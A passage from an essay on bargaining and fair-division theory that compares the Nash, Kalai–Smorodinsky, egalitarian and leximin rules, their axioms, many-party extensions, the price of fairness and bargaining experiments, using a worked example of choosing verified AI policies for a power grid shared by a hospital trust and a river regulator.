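| (0.25, 0.60), as today | (0.65, 0.80) |
| (0.60, 0.60), if the trust had better generators | about (0.775, 0.717) |
| (0.25, 0.75), if the river ran cooler | (0.55, 0.825) |
| (0.25, 0.40), if the river ran warmer | about (0.75, 0.733) |

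A party with a better fallback gets a better deal. Small errors in the baseline don't change the choice on the grid, because B is a corner. If only the trust's baseline changes, B remains the choice as long as that baseline is no higher than 0.35. If only the regulator's baseline changes, B remains the choice as long as that baseline is between about 0.53 and 0.70.

A baseline differs from an outside option, which is an alternative that a party could leave the bargain to take. Binmore and colleagues, in their 1989 survey, place the baseline at what the parties get while they are still disagreeing or if talks collapse by accident. An outside option matters only if it beats what the party would get from the bargain. Suppose the trust currently has a 0.25 chance but could abandon the project and install generators that would give it 0.60. B gives the trust 0.65, so its threat to leave isn't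 credible and the bargain stays at B. If the generators would give it 0.70, the trust gets 0.70 and the regulator gets what remains, about 0.767. Designers who put those generators into the baseline would instead give the trust 0.825.

The parties may also try to change the baseline. In 1953 Nash analysed a version in which each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these threats set the baseline. The last row of the table shows what the trust could win if it could make the power stations run harder, and so heat the river more, whenever there was no deal. Such a threat works only if it is binding. Fixing the baseline at present operation before talks begin removes the incentive to make threats. Some designers have proposed using a lottery over which party decides alone as the baseline, which doesn't depend on present operation. A later section examines this proposal.

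Nash considered only cases in which both parties can gain. If C were the only verified policy, the regulator could never rise above 0.60, so every product would be zero. The rule would rank C no higher than leaving the AI off, although C helps the trust greatly and harms nobody. An obvious fix is to hold the regulator at its baseline, leave it out of the product and maximise the trust's gain.

But the repair makes the outcome jump when an excluded party becomes able to gain even slightly. Suppose a policy D also passes, with chances of 0.30 for the trust and 0.61 for the regulator. The regulator can now gain a little, so it re-enters the product, and the rule picks C with probability about 0.46 and D otherwise. The trust's chance falls from 0.95 to 0.60 so that the regulator's can rise from 0.60 to about 0.605. This happens because the rule is invariant to rescaling, so its choice depends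 only on the share of its possible gain that each party gets, which here is about half for both.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* illustrates the same weakness with money. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens, which Alice can sell for a penny each and Bob for $10 million each. The Nash rule gives them 50 tokens each. Both would do far better if Bob took every token and shared the proceeds. The post argues that the mistake is leaving such deals out of the feasible set. If the set includes them, and Alice and Bob both value money in proportion to its amount, then under the Nash rule Bob sells all the tokens and they split the billion dollars equally. One reader replied that an equal split puts no value on Bob's better exchange rate.

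A regulator can't take cash in return for a warmer river, but the trust could pay for extra cooling at the power stations. This might lower the river's temperature by more than D does and leave the trust worse off by much less than 0.35. Designers should look for packages like this and verify them before applying the rule, because it only selects from the options already in the table.

### A worst state as the origin

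Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, adapt the product to rank all of society's options. They replace the baseline of failed talks with an origin, an alternative that is one of the worst states for every individual. The welfare function multiplies everyone's utilities measured from that origin, or equivalently adds their logarithms.

For the grid, the natural origin is a year in which both requirements are certain to fail, so both utilities are zero at probability 0. The product is then 0.225 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.57 for C. The best lottery picks C with probability 11/12 and B otherwise. Its product is about 0.570, and its chances of meeting the two requirements are about (0.925, 0.617). With the same policies and utilities, the Nash bargaining rule gives the regulator 0.80.

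The two answers suit different kinds of authority. A government that can impose the policy may prefer the worst-state origin because it doesn't let today's river temperature determine who benefits. That origin is less useful when all parties must sign, since the regulator would be agreeing in return for an improvement of less than two percentage points. It also requires a single state that is worst for every party. A state in which both requirements fail is the worst for both the trust and the regulator, but if one party wanted a power station open and another wanted it closed, and neither cared about anything else, no such state would exist.

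## Equalising gains: the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules

Under the Nash rule, a party can end up worse off because its options have improved. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed this with two problems with a baseline of (0, 0). In the first, the other corners of the feasible set are (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and the Nash rule gives each party 0.75. In the second, the corner (1, 0.7) replaces (0.75, 0.75). Whatever party 1 receives, party 2 can now have at least as much as before. If party 1 gets 0.75, for example, party 2 can get 0.775. But the Nash rule picks (1, 0.7), so party 2 drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

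The same thing could happen on the grid. Suppose a better verifier proves a fourth policy, F, which gives the trust 0.95 and the regulator 0.76. F is as good as C for the trust and much better for the river, and some lotteries between A and F are better than B for both parties. The Nash rule now picks F, which raises the trust's chance from 0.65 to 0.95 and lowers the regulator's from 0.80 to 0.76.

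A regulator that expected this might hold back the river data that the verifier needs to prove F. De Clippel (2010), in *Egalitarianism under Incomplete Information*, argues more generally that people have a reliable incentive to look for and reveal new options only if the rule is monotonic, meaning that nobody loses when more options become available. A safe-AI programme expects its verifiers and controllers to improve every year, so it would often face this problem.

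Beyond B, the regulator used to lose about 0.007 for each extra 0.01 the trust gained. With F available, it loses only 0.002, so the Nash rule gives the trust more. The smaller loss may justify the outcome, but it gives the regulator no reason to cooperate.

If the grid already runs on B by agreement, the parties could make B the new baseline before they consider F. The Nash rule would then give (0.70, 0.81), which is better than B for both. The drawback is that the result would then depend on the order of the proofs. If F had passed before the first agreement, the regulator would have 0.76.

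### The line to the ideal point

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, reports that Nash himself had expressed misgivings about that axiom in 1953. Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Pareto-optimality, symmetry and rescaling invariance, but replaced contraction independence with what is now called individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the feasible set grows but one party's largest possible gain stays the same, the other party must not end up worse off.

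Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. To find its outcome, draw a straight line from the baseline to the ideal point and take the last feasible point on it. On the grid, the line runs from (0.25, 0.60) to (0.95, 0.90). B lies slightly above it, because B gives the regulator 67% of its largest possible gain and the trust only 57%. The rule therefore moves from B towards C until the percentages match. If q is the chance of C, this happens when

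(0.40 + 0.30q)/0.70 = (0.20 − 0.20q)/0.30,

which gives q = 2/23. The rule picks B with chance 21/23 and C with chance 2/23. Each party gets 14/23 of its largest possible gain, or about 61%, and the chances are about (0.676, 0.783).

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives a short proof that the axioms lead to this rule. Here is that proof applied to the grid.

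1. Divide the trust's gains by 0.70 and the regulator's by 0.30. The baseline is now (0, 0), the ideal point is (1, 1), and the last feasible point on the line between them is about (0.609, 0.609). By rescaling invariance, the choice of policy stays the same.
2. Imagine a smaller problem whose feasible set has only the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.609, 0.609). It looks the same when the parties swap places, so symmetry and Pareto-optimality require (0.609, 0.609).
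3. Now add everything else that the grid can deliver. Neither party's largest possible gain changes, so by individual monotonicity neither may lose. No feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other, so the choice must stay where it is.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky proof adds options to a smaller symmetric problem, the reverse of Nash's proof, which removes options from a larger one. Kıbrıs credits Roth with noticing in 1979 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky proof needs monotonicity only for enlargements that leave the whole ideal point unchanged.

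F is an enlargement of that kind because neither party gets more from F than it could already get from A or C. When F passes, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks F with probability 15/22 and A otherwise. The trust's chance rises from about 0.676 to 0.727 and the regulator's from about 0.783 to 0.805, so both have reason to help with the proof.

### The influence of best cases

The rule achieves this by paying attention to outcomes that nobody will get. Policy A leaves the trust no better off than it is today, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it no chance at all in the original example. Yet A sets the regulator's best case, and the outcome depends on it:

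| Regulator's chance under A | Trust's outcome | Regulator's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 0.706 | about 0.763 |
| 0.90, as in the example | about 0.676 | about 0.783 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | about 0.623 | about 0.813 |

The Nash rule picks B in all four cases. A loose proof alone could produce the first row. If the verifier can guarantee only 0.85 for A, the regulator loses 0.02 because of a bound on a policy that would never have run.

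The table also shows that a party can exploit the rule, getting more by raising its own best case. This gives each party an incentive to put its effort into submitting extreme policies. Relative utilitarianism has the opposite effect, because a higher best case makes each of a party's gains count for less.

Counting only outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline limits the exploitation but does not end it. Suppose the regulator submits a policy that guarantees a cool river but is certain to interrupt the hospital's supply, (0, 1.00). The trust would veto that policy. But a lottery that picks it with probability 8/13 and B otherwise leaves the trust exactly at its baseline and gives the regulator about 0.923, which becomes the regulator's new best case. The rule then gives the regulator about 0.791, up from about 0.783. In a variant by Kalai and Rosenthal, which Thomson also describes,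 each party's best case is its highest utility anywhere in the feasible set. The regulator's best case would then be 1.00, and it would get about 0.810.

Individual monotonicity also allows a party to lose when an option is added. Adding A to B and C lowers the trust's chance from 0.74 to about 0.676, the reverse of what happened when A failed its late check. The axiom protects a party only when the other's best case stays the same, and A raises the regulator's best case. The trust now has a reason to obstruct the proof of A, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve.

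Like the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is biased against cautious parties. Kıbrıs reports that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved this for both rules in 1981.

### Equal gains

To rule out every loss of this kind, the parties need strong monotonicity, which requires that nobody loses when the feasible set grows, even if the best cases change. No rule can combine this with Pareto-optimality, symmetry and rescaling invariance. Strong monotonicity implies individual monotonicity, so such a rule would have to be the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which violates strong monotonicity when A is added.

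Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, gave up rescaling invariance. That leads to the egalitarian rule. On the grid, B gives the trust a gain of 0.40 and the regulator 0.20, so the rule mixes in some of A. If p is the chance of A, the gains are equal when

0.40 − 0.40p = 0.20 + 0.10p,

which gives p = 0.4. The rule picks B with chance 60% and A with chance 40%. Each party gains 0.24, and the chances are (0.49, 0.84).

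The proof resembles the previous one. Start with a square whose corners, measured in gains, are (0, 0), (0.24, 0), (0, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.24). The choice is (0.24, 0.24), because symmetry requires equal gains and no rule should choose an outcome if another is better for both parties. Adding the rest of the grid's feasible set raises both parties' best cases, so individual monotonicity would not be enough here. Under strong monotonicity, neither party may lose from the addition. Since (0.24, 0.24) is Pareto-optimal on the grid, it remains the choice.

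When F passes, the equal gains rise from 0.24 to 0.25. When A fails, they fall to 0.20 if the parties can discard part of a gain. No party ever gains from a failed proof. The order of the proofs doesn't matter either. If the parties treat (0.49, 0.84) as their new baseline before adding F, they gain another 0.01 each and reach the same outcome. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the approach to problems in which smaller groups of parties can make their own deals. Given some other weak axioms, egalitarian rules are again the only monotonic ones.

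The drawback of the egalitarian rule is that the parties must accept an interpersonal comparison, counting 0.24 more chance of an uninterrupted supply as equal to 0.24 more chance of a year without a breach. A party also does worse under this rule when it inflates its scale, so the trust has an incentive to claim that a secure supply hardly matters to it, though a hospital might find that hard to say in public.

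The egalitarian rule is one of Kalai's proportional rules, which keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio. Symmetry makes that ratio one to one. The designers could use a different ratio to repair the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives gains in the ratio 7 to 3 on the grid. If the parties applied that rule once and kept the ratio for all later revisions, they would get the same outcome today, and nobody would lose when a new policy passed. Extreme policies submitted after the first agreement would no longer change anyone's claim. Each party would still want to submit them before the agreement, so the parties would need to close the list of policies that count towards the ideal point.

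### When equality wastes something

If C is the only policy that has passed, the egalitarian rule has the same problem as the Nash rule. The largest equal gain is zero, so the AI stays off and the hospital keeps a 0.25 chance when it could have 0.95.

The result looks worse when the regulator gains only a little. Suppose policy G gives (0.95, 0.65) and is the only policy that passes. The trust gains 0.70 and the regulator gains 0.05, and the trust can't transfer any of its gain to the regulator. Most of the theory assumes that parties can discard part of a gain. Here, equalising the gains at 0.05 would require someone to run G and then deliberately interrupt the hospital's supply until the hospital's chance fell to 0.30.

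Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, because equalising gains seems to require making one party worse off even when that helps nobody. The usual reply is that the rule is meant to help whichever party gains least, and Kıbrıs defines it as the rule that makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Equality is then a side effect of having policies that trade one party's gain for the other's. Where no such policies exist, a party that cares about the smallest gain wouldn't object to G, because interrupting the hospital's supply wouldn't raise the regulator's gain above 0.05.

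The leximin rule puts this reply into practice. It maximises the smallest gain, then breaks ties by maximising the next smallest, and so on. If C is the only verified policy, every lottery between C and the baseline gives the regulator a gain of zero, so leximin maximises the trust's gain and picks C. If G is the only verified policy, it picks G. With A, B and C all available, it gives (0.49, 0.84), the same as the egalitarian rule.

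Leximin can also be applied to each party's gain as a fraction of the largest gain it could get. Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) uses this version to extend the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which can waste gains when there are three or more parties. The result can be adapted to derive the leximin choice associated with John Rawls.

Leximin violates strong monotonicity. When only C is verified, the trust gets 0.95. Once A and B also pass, it gets 0.49, so it would rather they had failed. De Clippel presents an argument, known since the 1950s, that every rule that wastes nothing has this problem. If A were the only verified policy, such a rule would pick it and give the regulator 0.90. If C were the only one, the rule would give the trust 0.95. When both are available, strong monotonicity would require at least 0.95 for the trust and 0.90 for the regulator,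 and no lottery can give them both that much. *The lexicographic egalitarian solution* (1988) therefore derives leximin from Pareto-optimality, equal treatment and only a restricted form of monotonicity.

A second weakness of leximin worries me more for this application. In the earlier case where only C and D had passed, D gives (0.30, 0.61).

The Nash rule cut the trust's chance from 0.95 to 0.60 to give the regulator about half a percentage point, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does nearly the same, giving about (0.613, 0.605). Leximin picks D outright, so the trust gives up 0.65 for the regulator to gain 0.01, and it would give up just as much if the regulator gained only a thousandth of that. The reply to the levelling-down objection doesn't help, because the regulator does benefit here.

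As with the Nash rule, the remedy is to look for packages in which one party compensates the other. Economists often assume that such transfers are always possible, which also removes the conflict between strong monotonicity and Pareto-optimality. De Clippel proves that the conflict remains when parties have private information, even if they can pay each other, because the rule must also give them reasons to report truthfully.

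### The four rules against the axioms

The table below covers two parties who can both gain and may discard gains, and it ignores ties. It uses the version of Arrow's independence that lets a rule use the parties' utilities for the two options being ranked, because none of the four rules could satisfy it using ranks alone. The last row extends the earlier result about lotteries that beat both their prizes. Peitler and Schlag show that the conflict with expected utility comes from symmetry, so it affects the egalitarian rule too. That rule ranks a coin toss between A and C above either policy alone, because the smallest gain is 0.15 from the coin toss and zero from either policy.

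The utilitarian rule's failures of monotonicity are easy to miss because it already gives the trust everything on the grid. If a new policy gave (0.75, 0.85), the rule would choose it over C because its total is 1.60 and C's is 1.55. The trust would then fall from 0.95 to 0.75, even though neither party's best case had changed.

Kıbrıs points out that a dictatorial rule, which gives one party its best outcome and holds the other at the baseline, satisfies rescaling invariance, contraction independence and strong monotonicity together. The parties have to choose among these three properties because they also want symmetry, which requires equal treatment.

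| Property | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in part: no other outcome is better for both |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each party gains something | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new zero for one party changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescaling invariance (new zero or unit) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
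| Contraction independence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Arrow's independence, using utilities | Yes | If the baseline is fixed | No | If the baseline is fixed |
| Ranks lotteries by expected utility | Yes | No | No | No |

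## What happens when there are many parties

That table covers two parties, but a national grid affects many more. Although the definitions of the rules extend easily to any number of parties, some of the table's entries become false once there are more than two.

Suppose the consumer group from the voting example joins the trust and the regulator, and only two policies pass verification. The river plan gives the regulator and the consumer group their largest possible gains and the trust nothing. The hospital plan gives the trust and the consumer group their largest possible gains and the regulator nothing. A coin toss between the plans would give the trust and the regulator half of their largest gains and the consumer group its full gain.

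The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can't choose the toss, because it must give all three parties the same fraction of their largest possible gains, and the toss gives them different fractions. In every lottery over the two plans and the baseline, the group's fraction is the sum of the other two, so the three are equal only at zero. The rule therefore leaves the AI off, although everyone would gain from the toss. The example comes from Roth (1979), *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*. If the parties could discard gains, the rule would give each of them half of its largest possible gain. Compared with the toss, the group would lose half its gain and no one else would benefit.

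Imai's lexicographic version, which applies leximin to these fractions, picks the toss but gives up some monotonicity, as every such repair must. Roth proved that with three or more parties, no Pareto-optimal and symmetric rule can guarantee that adding options never reduces a party's gain when every party's largest possible gain stays the same. In a slightly simplified version of the proof, the first options are the river plan and the hospital plan, and any Pareto-optimal choice between them gives the consumer group its largest gain. If an expensive plan also passes, it gives the trust and the regulator their largest gains and the group nothing. The three parties are then in identical positions, so symmetry and Pareto-optimality require that each get two thirds of its largest gain. The group therefore loses a third of its gain, although no party's largest possible gain has changed.

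*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) sets out the weaker guarantee that Imai used. It protects a party only if the new options don't change what the other parties could jointly get. The expensive plan doesn't meet that condition, because the trust and the regulator could not both get their largest gains before it was added.

The egalitarian rule also wastes more with three parties. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, considers three parties who can gain up to 1, 2 and 3 respectively without affecting one another. The egalitarian rule gives each party 1, while leximin gives them 1, 2 and 3. But Lensberg warns that leximin can jump when the problem changes slightly, so its users should worry about the quality of their data. Suppose new data show that each unit given up by party 2 or party 3 would raise party 1's gain by 0.001. Leximin then gives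 all three about 1.003, so party 3 loses two thirds of its gain because of an effect that a verifier might easily have missed.

Some other two-party results fail completely when there are more parties. Perles and Maschler proposed a rule for two parties under which nobody loses by settling before they know which of two bargaining problems they will face. *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) shows that no rule can satisfy the same axioms with three parties.

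Nash's axioms and proof work for any number of parties. Nash stated the result only for two, and Lensberg suggests this was probably because larger groups can form coalitions. The model gives every party a veto and assumes that no smaller group can achieve anything alone. If the trust and the consumer group could run the AI without the regulator, they could demand more than the model allows.

### Agreements that subgroups would reopen

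The consumer group now joins the original grid example. It wants bills to stay under a cap for the year, which is certain under policy C and impossible today or under A or B. The table shows each party's gain before and after the group joins.

| Rule | Trust and regulator, before | Trust, regulator and group, after |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.40, 0.20 | about 0.467, 0.10, 0.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | about 0.426, 0.183 | 0.35, 0.15, 0.50 |
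| Egalitarian | 0.24, 0.24 | about 0.218 each |

The Nash rule now picks C with chance two thirds and A otherwise. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule tosses a coin between A and C.

Suppose the parties have agreed on the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, and the specification guarantees the group its 0.50. The trust could then point out that only two parties still have anything to settle, and ask to apply the same rule to what remains. With the group's guarantee in place, the trust could gain at most 0.70 and the regulator at most 0.15. The largest feasible equal fractions of those amounts give the trust about 0.51 and the regulator about 0.11. The trust therefore gains a lot by reopening the agreement, and it can justify its demand using the rule that produced the agreement.

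This can't happen under the Nash rule. If one party's gain is fixed, the outcome with the largest product of all three gains also has the largest product of the other two, so the trust and the regulator would stay at 0.467 and 0.10.

Economists call this property consistency. Lensberg illustrates it with a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who build a house and let an arbiter divide the payment. The bricklayer finishes, collects the agreed share and leaves. The painter would be surprised if the arbiter then granted the carpenter's demand for a larger share of what is left.

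Harsanyi used a two-party version of consistency in 1959 to show that if every pair settles by the Nash rule, larger groups must too. Lensberg proved a stronger result without assuming contraction independence. He showed that the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies consistency, Pareto-optimality, rescaling invariance and anonymity (the parties' names don't matter).

The proof builds a large symmetric problem around a small one. It starts with two parties whose utilities have been rescaled so that the Nash rule gives each a gain of 1. It then adds more parties and arranges them in a circle, so that each faces its neighbour in a copy of the original problem. Everyone now has the same role, so anonymity and Pareto-optimality give everyone a gain of 1. When the gains of all but the original two are fixed, consistency requires that those two also get 1 each. Mixing the copies adds some unwanted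 options to the original problem, and shrinking these takes more and more parties, so the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of potential parties. If similar problems must have similar outcomes, three parties are enough. Thomson (2020) confirms in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity* that three is the minimum.

If individual monotonicity replaces rescaling invariance in Lensberg's theorem, the only possible rule is leximin. Under another of his theorems, which drops both axioms and anonymity, any consistent, continuous and Pareto-optimal rule must give each party's gain a score and maximise the sum of the scores. If multiplying everyone's gains by the same number also shouldn't change the choice, and the parties count equally, the score for a gain g is −g^(−ρ)/ρ for some number ρ above −1, or log g when ρ is 0. Values of ρ near −1 approach the utilitarian rule, 0 gives the Nash rule,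 and very large values approach the rule that helps whoever gains least. On the two-party grid, every ρ from about −0.4 to 1 selects policy B. The designers could therefore disagree considerably about how much to favour the party with the smaller gain and still choose the same policy, provided they accept the parties' units as comparable, which every rule in this family except the Nash rule requires.

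Lensberg had public services in mind, such as municipal electricity companies that each try to treat their own customers fairly. Consistency is necessary for their separate decisions to fit one overall idea of fairness. This matters for AI systems too, since a country might have separate specifications, with overlapping parties, for its grid, hospitals and water supply.

Settling disputes one pair at a time doesn't always reach the overall answer, though. Suppose three parties can have gains of (1, 1, 1) or (1.5, 1.5, 0), or a lottery between them. The even lottery gives (1.25, 1.25, 0.5). No pair applying the Nash rule would change this outcome if the third party's gain had to stay the same. But the product of the three gains is about 0.78, compared with 1 for (1, 1, 1). To reach (1, 1, 1), the first two parties must give something up at the same time. The designers should therefore apply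 the rule to the full table.

### Who pays when a party joins

When the consumer group joins, the trust's gain under the Nash rule rises from 0.40 to about 0.467, because the group also wants C, the trust's favourite. The regulator's gain falls by half.

Thomson (1983), in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, required instead that none of the original parties gain when newcomers arrive and the available options stay the same. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2010), a chapter of Thomson's later book with Lensberg, describes this condition as a form of solidarity. Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies it together with anonymity, rescaling invariance, continuity and a weak form of Pareto-optimality. In the grid example, both original parties give something up under that rule and also under the egalitarian rule, which lacks rescaling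 invariance.

So the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules partly depends on whether the parties worry more about someone reopening a finished agreement or about someone profiting from a new arrival. The Nash rule does better when people divide something up. In *Monotonicity and competitive equilibrium in cake-cutting*, Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that when people who value parts of a cake differently share it under the Nash rule, no one who remains loses if the cake grows or someone leaves. Allies arise in the grid case because one policy can benefit both the trust and the consumer group, whereas each slice of cake goes to only one person.

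### Counting heads

The strongest ally a party can have is an exact copy of itself. If k identical trusts bargain with one regulator, the Nash rule maximises g₁ᵏ × g₂, where g₁ is each trust's gain and g₂ is the regulator's. With two or more trusts, each gains 0.70 × k/(k + 1).

| Number of identical trusts | Each trust's gain | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | about 0.47 | about 0.16 |
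| 9 | 0.63 | about 0.05 |

Copying a party doesn't change the Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian outcome, because the copy always has the same gain as the original and so adds no new condition. The utilitarian outcome does depend on the number of parties. With one regulator, the utilitarian rule selects the trust's favourite policy, but with two it selects B, and with five it selects A.

Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash Solutions and Replications of 2-Person Bargaining* (1977) showed that applying the ordinary Nash rule to p copies of one party and q copies of another gives the same outcome as a two-party Nash rule with weights p and q. A hospital group could therefore multiply its weight by nine by registering each of its nine hospitals separately, and three river authorities that merged to save money could lose two thirds of their combined weight.

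The Nash rule guarantees each of n parties at least 1/n of its largest possible gain. Moving from the Nash outcome to any other feasible one changes the parties' gains by percentages that add up to zero or less. Suppose an alternative gives one party its largest possible gain and leaves the other n − 1 parties with no gain. Their losses add up to (n − 1) × 100%, so the first party's gain can rise by at most that percentage, which would multiply it by n. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) states this guarantee for divisible goods. Against nine trusts, the regulator is guaranteed a tenth of its largest possible gain and gets about 16%, but registering more trusts lowers the guarantee.

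Rules that ignore headcounts have the opposite fault. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a million households with identical interests get no more weight than a single factory. A party can also exploit the egalitarian rule by registering a near-copy of itself. Suppose the trust adds one of its wards as a party, and every policy raises the ward's chance of an uninterrupted year by half as much as the trust's. The egalitarian rule maximizes the smallest gain, so it now chooses B, where the ward and the regulator each gain 0.20 and the trust's gain rises from 0.24 to 0.40. This doesn't work under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because the ward always gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain as the trust does.

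Under the Nash rule, the parties can prevent this kind of manipulation by fixing the total weight of each interest before anyone registers. If the nine hospitals each have a weight of one ninth, the outcome is B again. Bargaining theory does not settle whether the total should reflect patients, budgets or legal responsibilities, so someone still has to decide that.

Merging parties also hides information. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a hypothetical example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is badly wrong about both, but it correctly predicts 50% for the whole population. A single "public" column in the designers' table could hide similar errors. However, splitting the public into more groups leaves fewer survey responses for estimating each group's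 preferences.

### One outlier among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 parties bargain, and a change would double one party's gain. The Nash rule allows the change only if 2 × (1 − x)⁹⁹⁹ is at least 1, where x is the fraction of its gain that each of the other 999 loses, so x can be at most about 0.07%. Even if the change multiplied the one party's gain by 1,000, each of the others could lose at most about 0.7%.

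The utilitarian limit depends on the outlier's starting gain relative to the others'. If everyone starts with the same gain, the rule allows a loss of up to 0.1% for each of the others in return for doubling the outlier's gain. If the outlier starts with a tenth as much as the others, the limit falls to 0.01%. The Nash limit is the same either way.

The rules differ most when one party opposes everyone else. Suppose one policy gives 999 parties a gain of 1 each and the outlier nothing, and another gives the outlier 1 and the others nothing. The Nash rule picks the outlier's policy with a probability of one in 1,000. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules both pick it with a probability of one half, so the other 999 parties can expect only half of what they could have had. The outlier has even more power under the egalitarian rule if it can gain very little. If no policy can raise its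 gain above 0.01, the rule holds everyone to 0.01. Leximin lets the others gain more, but only if this doesn't reduce the outlier's gain.

A party that can't gain at all still makes every Nash product zero, and in a large group such a party is hard to avoid. If each of 1,000 parties independently has a 1% chance of being unable to gain, the chance that all of them can gain is about one in 23,000. Leaving such parties out of the product, the repair from the two-party case, would therefore be routine. (A party that rejects every policy is worse still, since it leaves no agreement to choose, and a later section discusses such parties.)

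The repair works better when there are many parties. With one trust and one regulator, adding policy D to C cut the trust's chance from 0.95 to 0.60. With 999 identical trusts, the Nash rule picks D with a chance of only about 0.1%, which lowers each trust's chance by about 0.0007. The regulator gets almost nothing. That may be acceptable if it is one interest among a thousand, but not if it represents everyone who lives along the river.

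### What fairness costs in total

Protecting parties who are expensive to help lowers the total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure this loss as a percentage of the largest possible total. When n parties all have the same largest possible gain, they prove that the loss is at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the Nash rule, and
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness, which is Imai's version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

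| Number of parties | Nash, largest loss | Max-min, largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 10 | about 47% | about 67% |
| 100 | 81% | about 96% |
| 1,000 | about 94% | about 99.6% |

The Nash formula is exact only when n is a square number. For two parties, *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers the limit from 8.6% to 6.7%.

An example with 100 parties and a shared budget of 100 units shows how the 81% loss arises. Suppose ten parties each need 10 units to reach their full gain of 1, and the other ninety each need 100. The utilitarian rule gives all the units to the first ten parties, for a total gain of 10. The Nash rule gives every party 1 unit, so the first ten gain 0.1 each and the other ninety gain 0.01 each. The total is 1.9, which is 81% less. Max-min fairness does worst when about half the parties need few units. If fifty parties need 2 units each and fifty need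 100 each, the utilitarian total is 50 and the max-min total is just under 2.

Those cases need extreme differences in how much of the shared resource parties need per unit of gain. If fifty parties need 1 unit each, fifty need 2 and there are 50 units to share, the Nash rule loses 25% of the total and max-min fairness loses a third. Applied studies also suggest that the worst cases are unusual. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites work by Dickerson and colleagues (2014) that found a small loss in the standard model of kidney exchange, and a 2022 study of American heart transplants in which the Nash rule lost less than max-min fairness. Neither study is much evidence about a table of AI policies, but the designers can calculate the loss for their own table. On the two-party grid, if each party's largest gain counts as 1, the Nash rule loses nothing, because its choice, B, also has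 the largest total. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule loses about 1.7%.

Counting every party's largest gain as 1 is harmless when utilities only represent each party's own choices. But if the parties regard their units as comparable, as health economists do with years of healthy life, their largest gains may differ, and the Nash rule can lose more of the total gain. On the grid, plain probabilities give a total gain of 0.70 under C and 0.60 under B, so the Nash rule loses about 14% by choosing B.

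*Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) gives a more extreme example with k parties. One party can have 1 if the others get nothing, or 1/k if each of the others gets some tiny amount. The Nash rule selects the second option, and with 100 parties it gives up nearly 99% of the total. Whether that is too much depends on what the tiny amounts are worth to the people who receive them, and the formula takes those values as inputs. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, treat the weight on fairness as something the designer must choose. They apply this to air traffic delays, where all parties at least measure their losses in the same unit, minutes.

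## Which outcomes people accept as fair in experiments

Mathematics doesn't determine how much total gain the designers should give up for fairness, so they might look at how people divide things in practice. Some economists pay pairs of people to bargain and record what they agree to. Others describe a division problem to people with no stake in it and ask which division is just. In both kinds of study, people usually compare what each side gets, a comparison the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules were designed to avoid.

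### One dollar and sixty chips

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, tested Nash's axioms on 60 male students, who sat face to face in pairs. Ten of the pairs had to agree on how to split a dollar or get nothing. All ten pairs split it equally.

Another ten pairs had the same task, except that one player could receive no more than 60 cents. The Nash rule would still give each player 50 cents, because the cap allows an equal split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give the capped player 37.5 cents and the other 62.5. Every pair again split the dollar equally, as contraction independence requires.

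The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth two cents each to one player and one cent each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, this task differs from the first only in its units of utility, so rescaling invariance requires 30 chips each, worth 60 cents and 30 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the player whose chips were worth more and 40 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents.

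Such complete agreement is rare, and sitting across a table from a stranger may have helped produce it. The experiment also assumes that everyone's utility is proportional to money, which weakens it as a test of Nash's theory because the theory allows people to value money differently.

### Bargaining over chances

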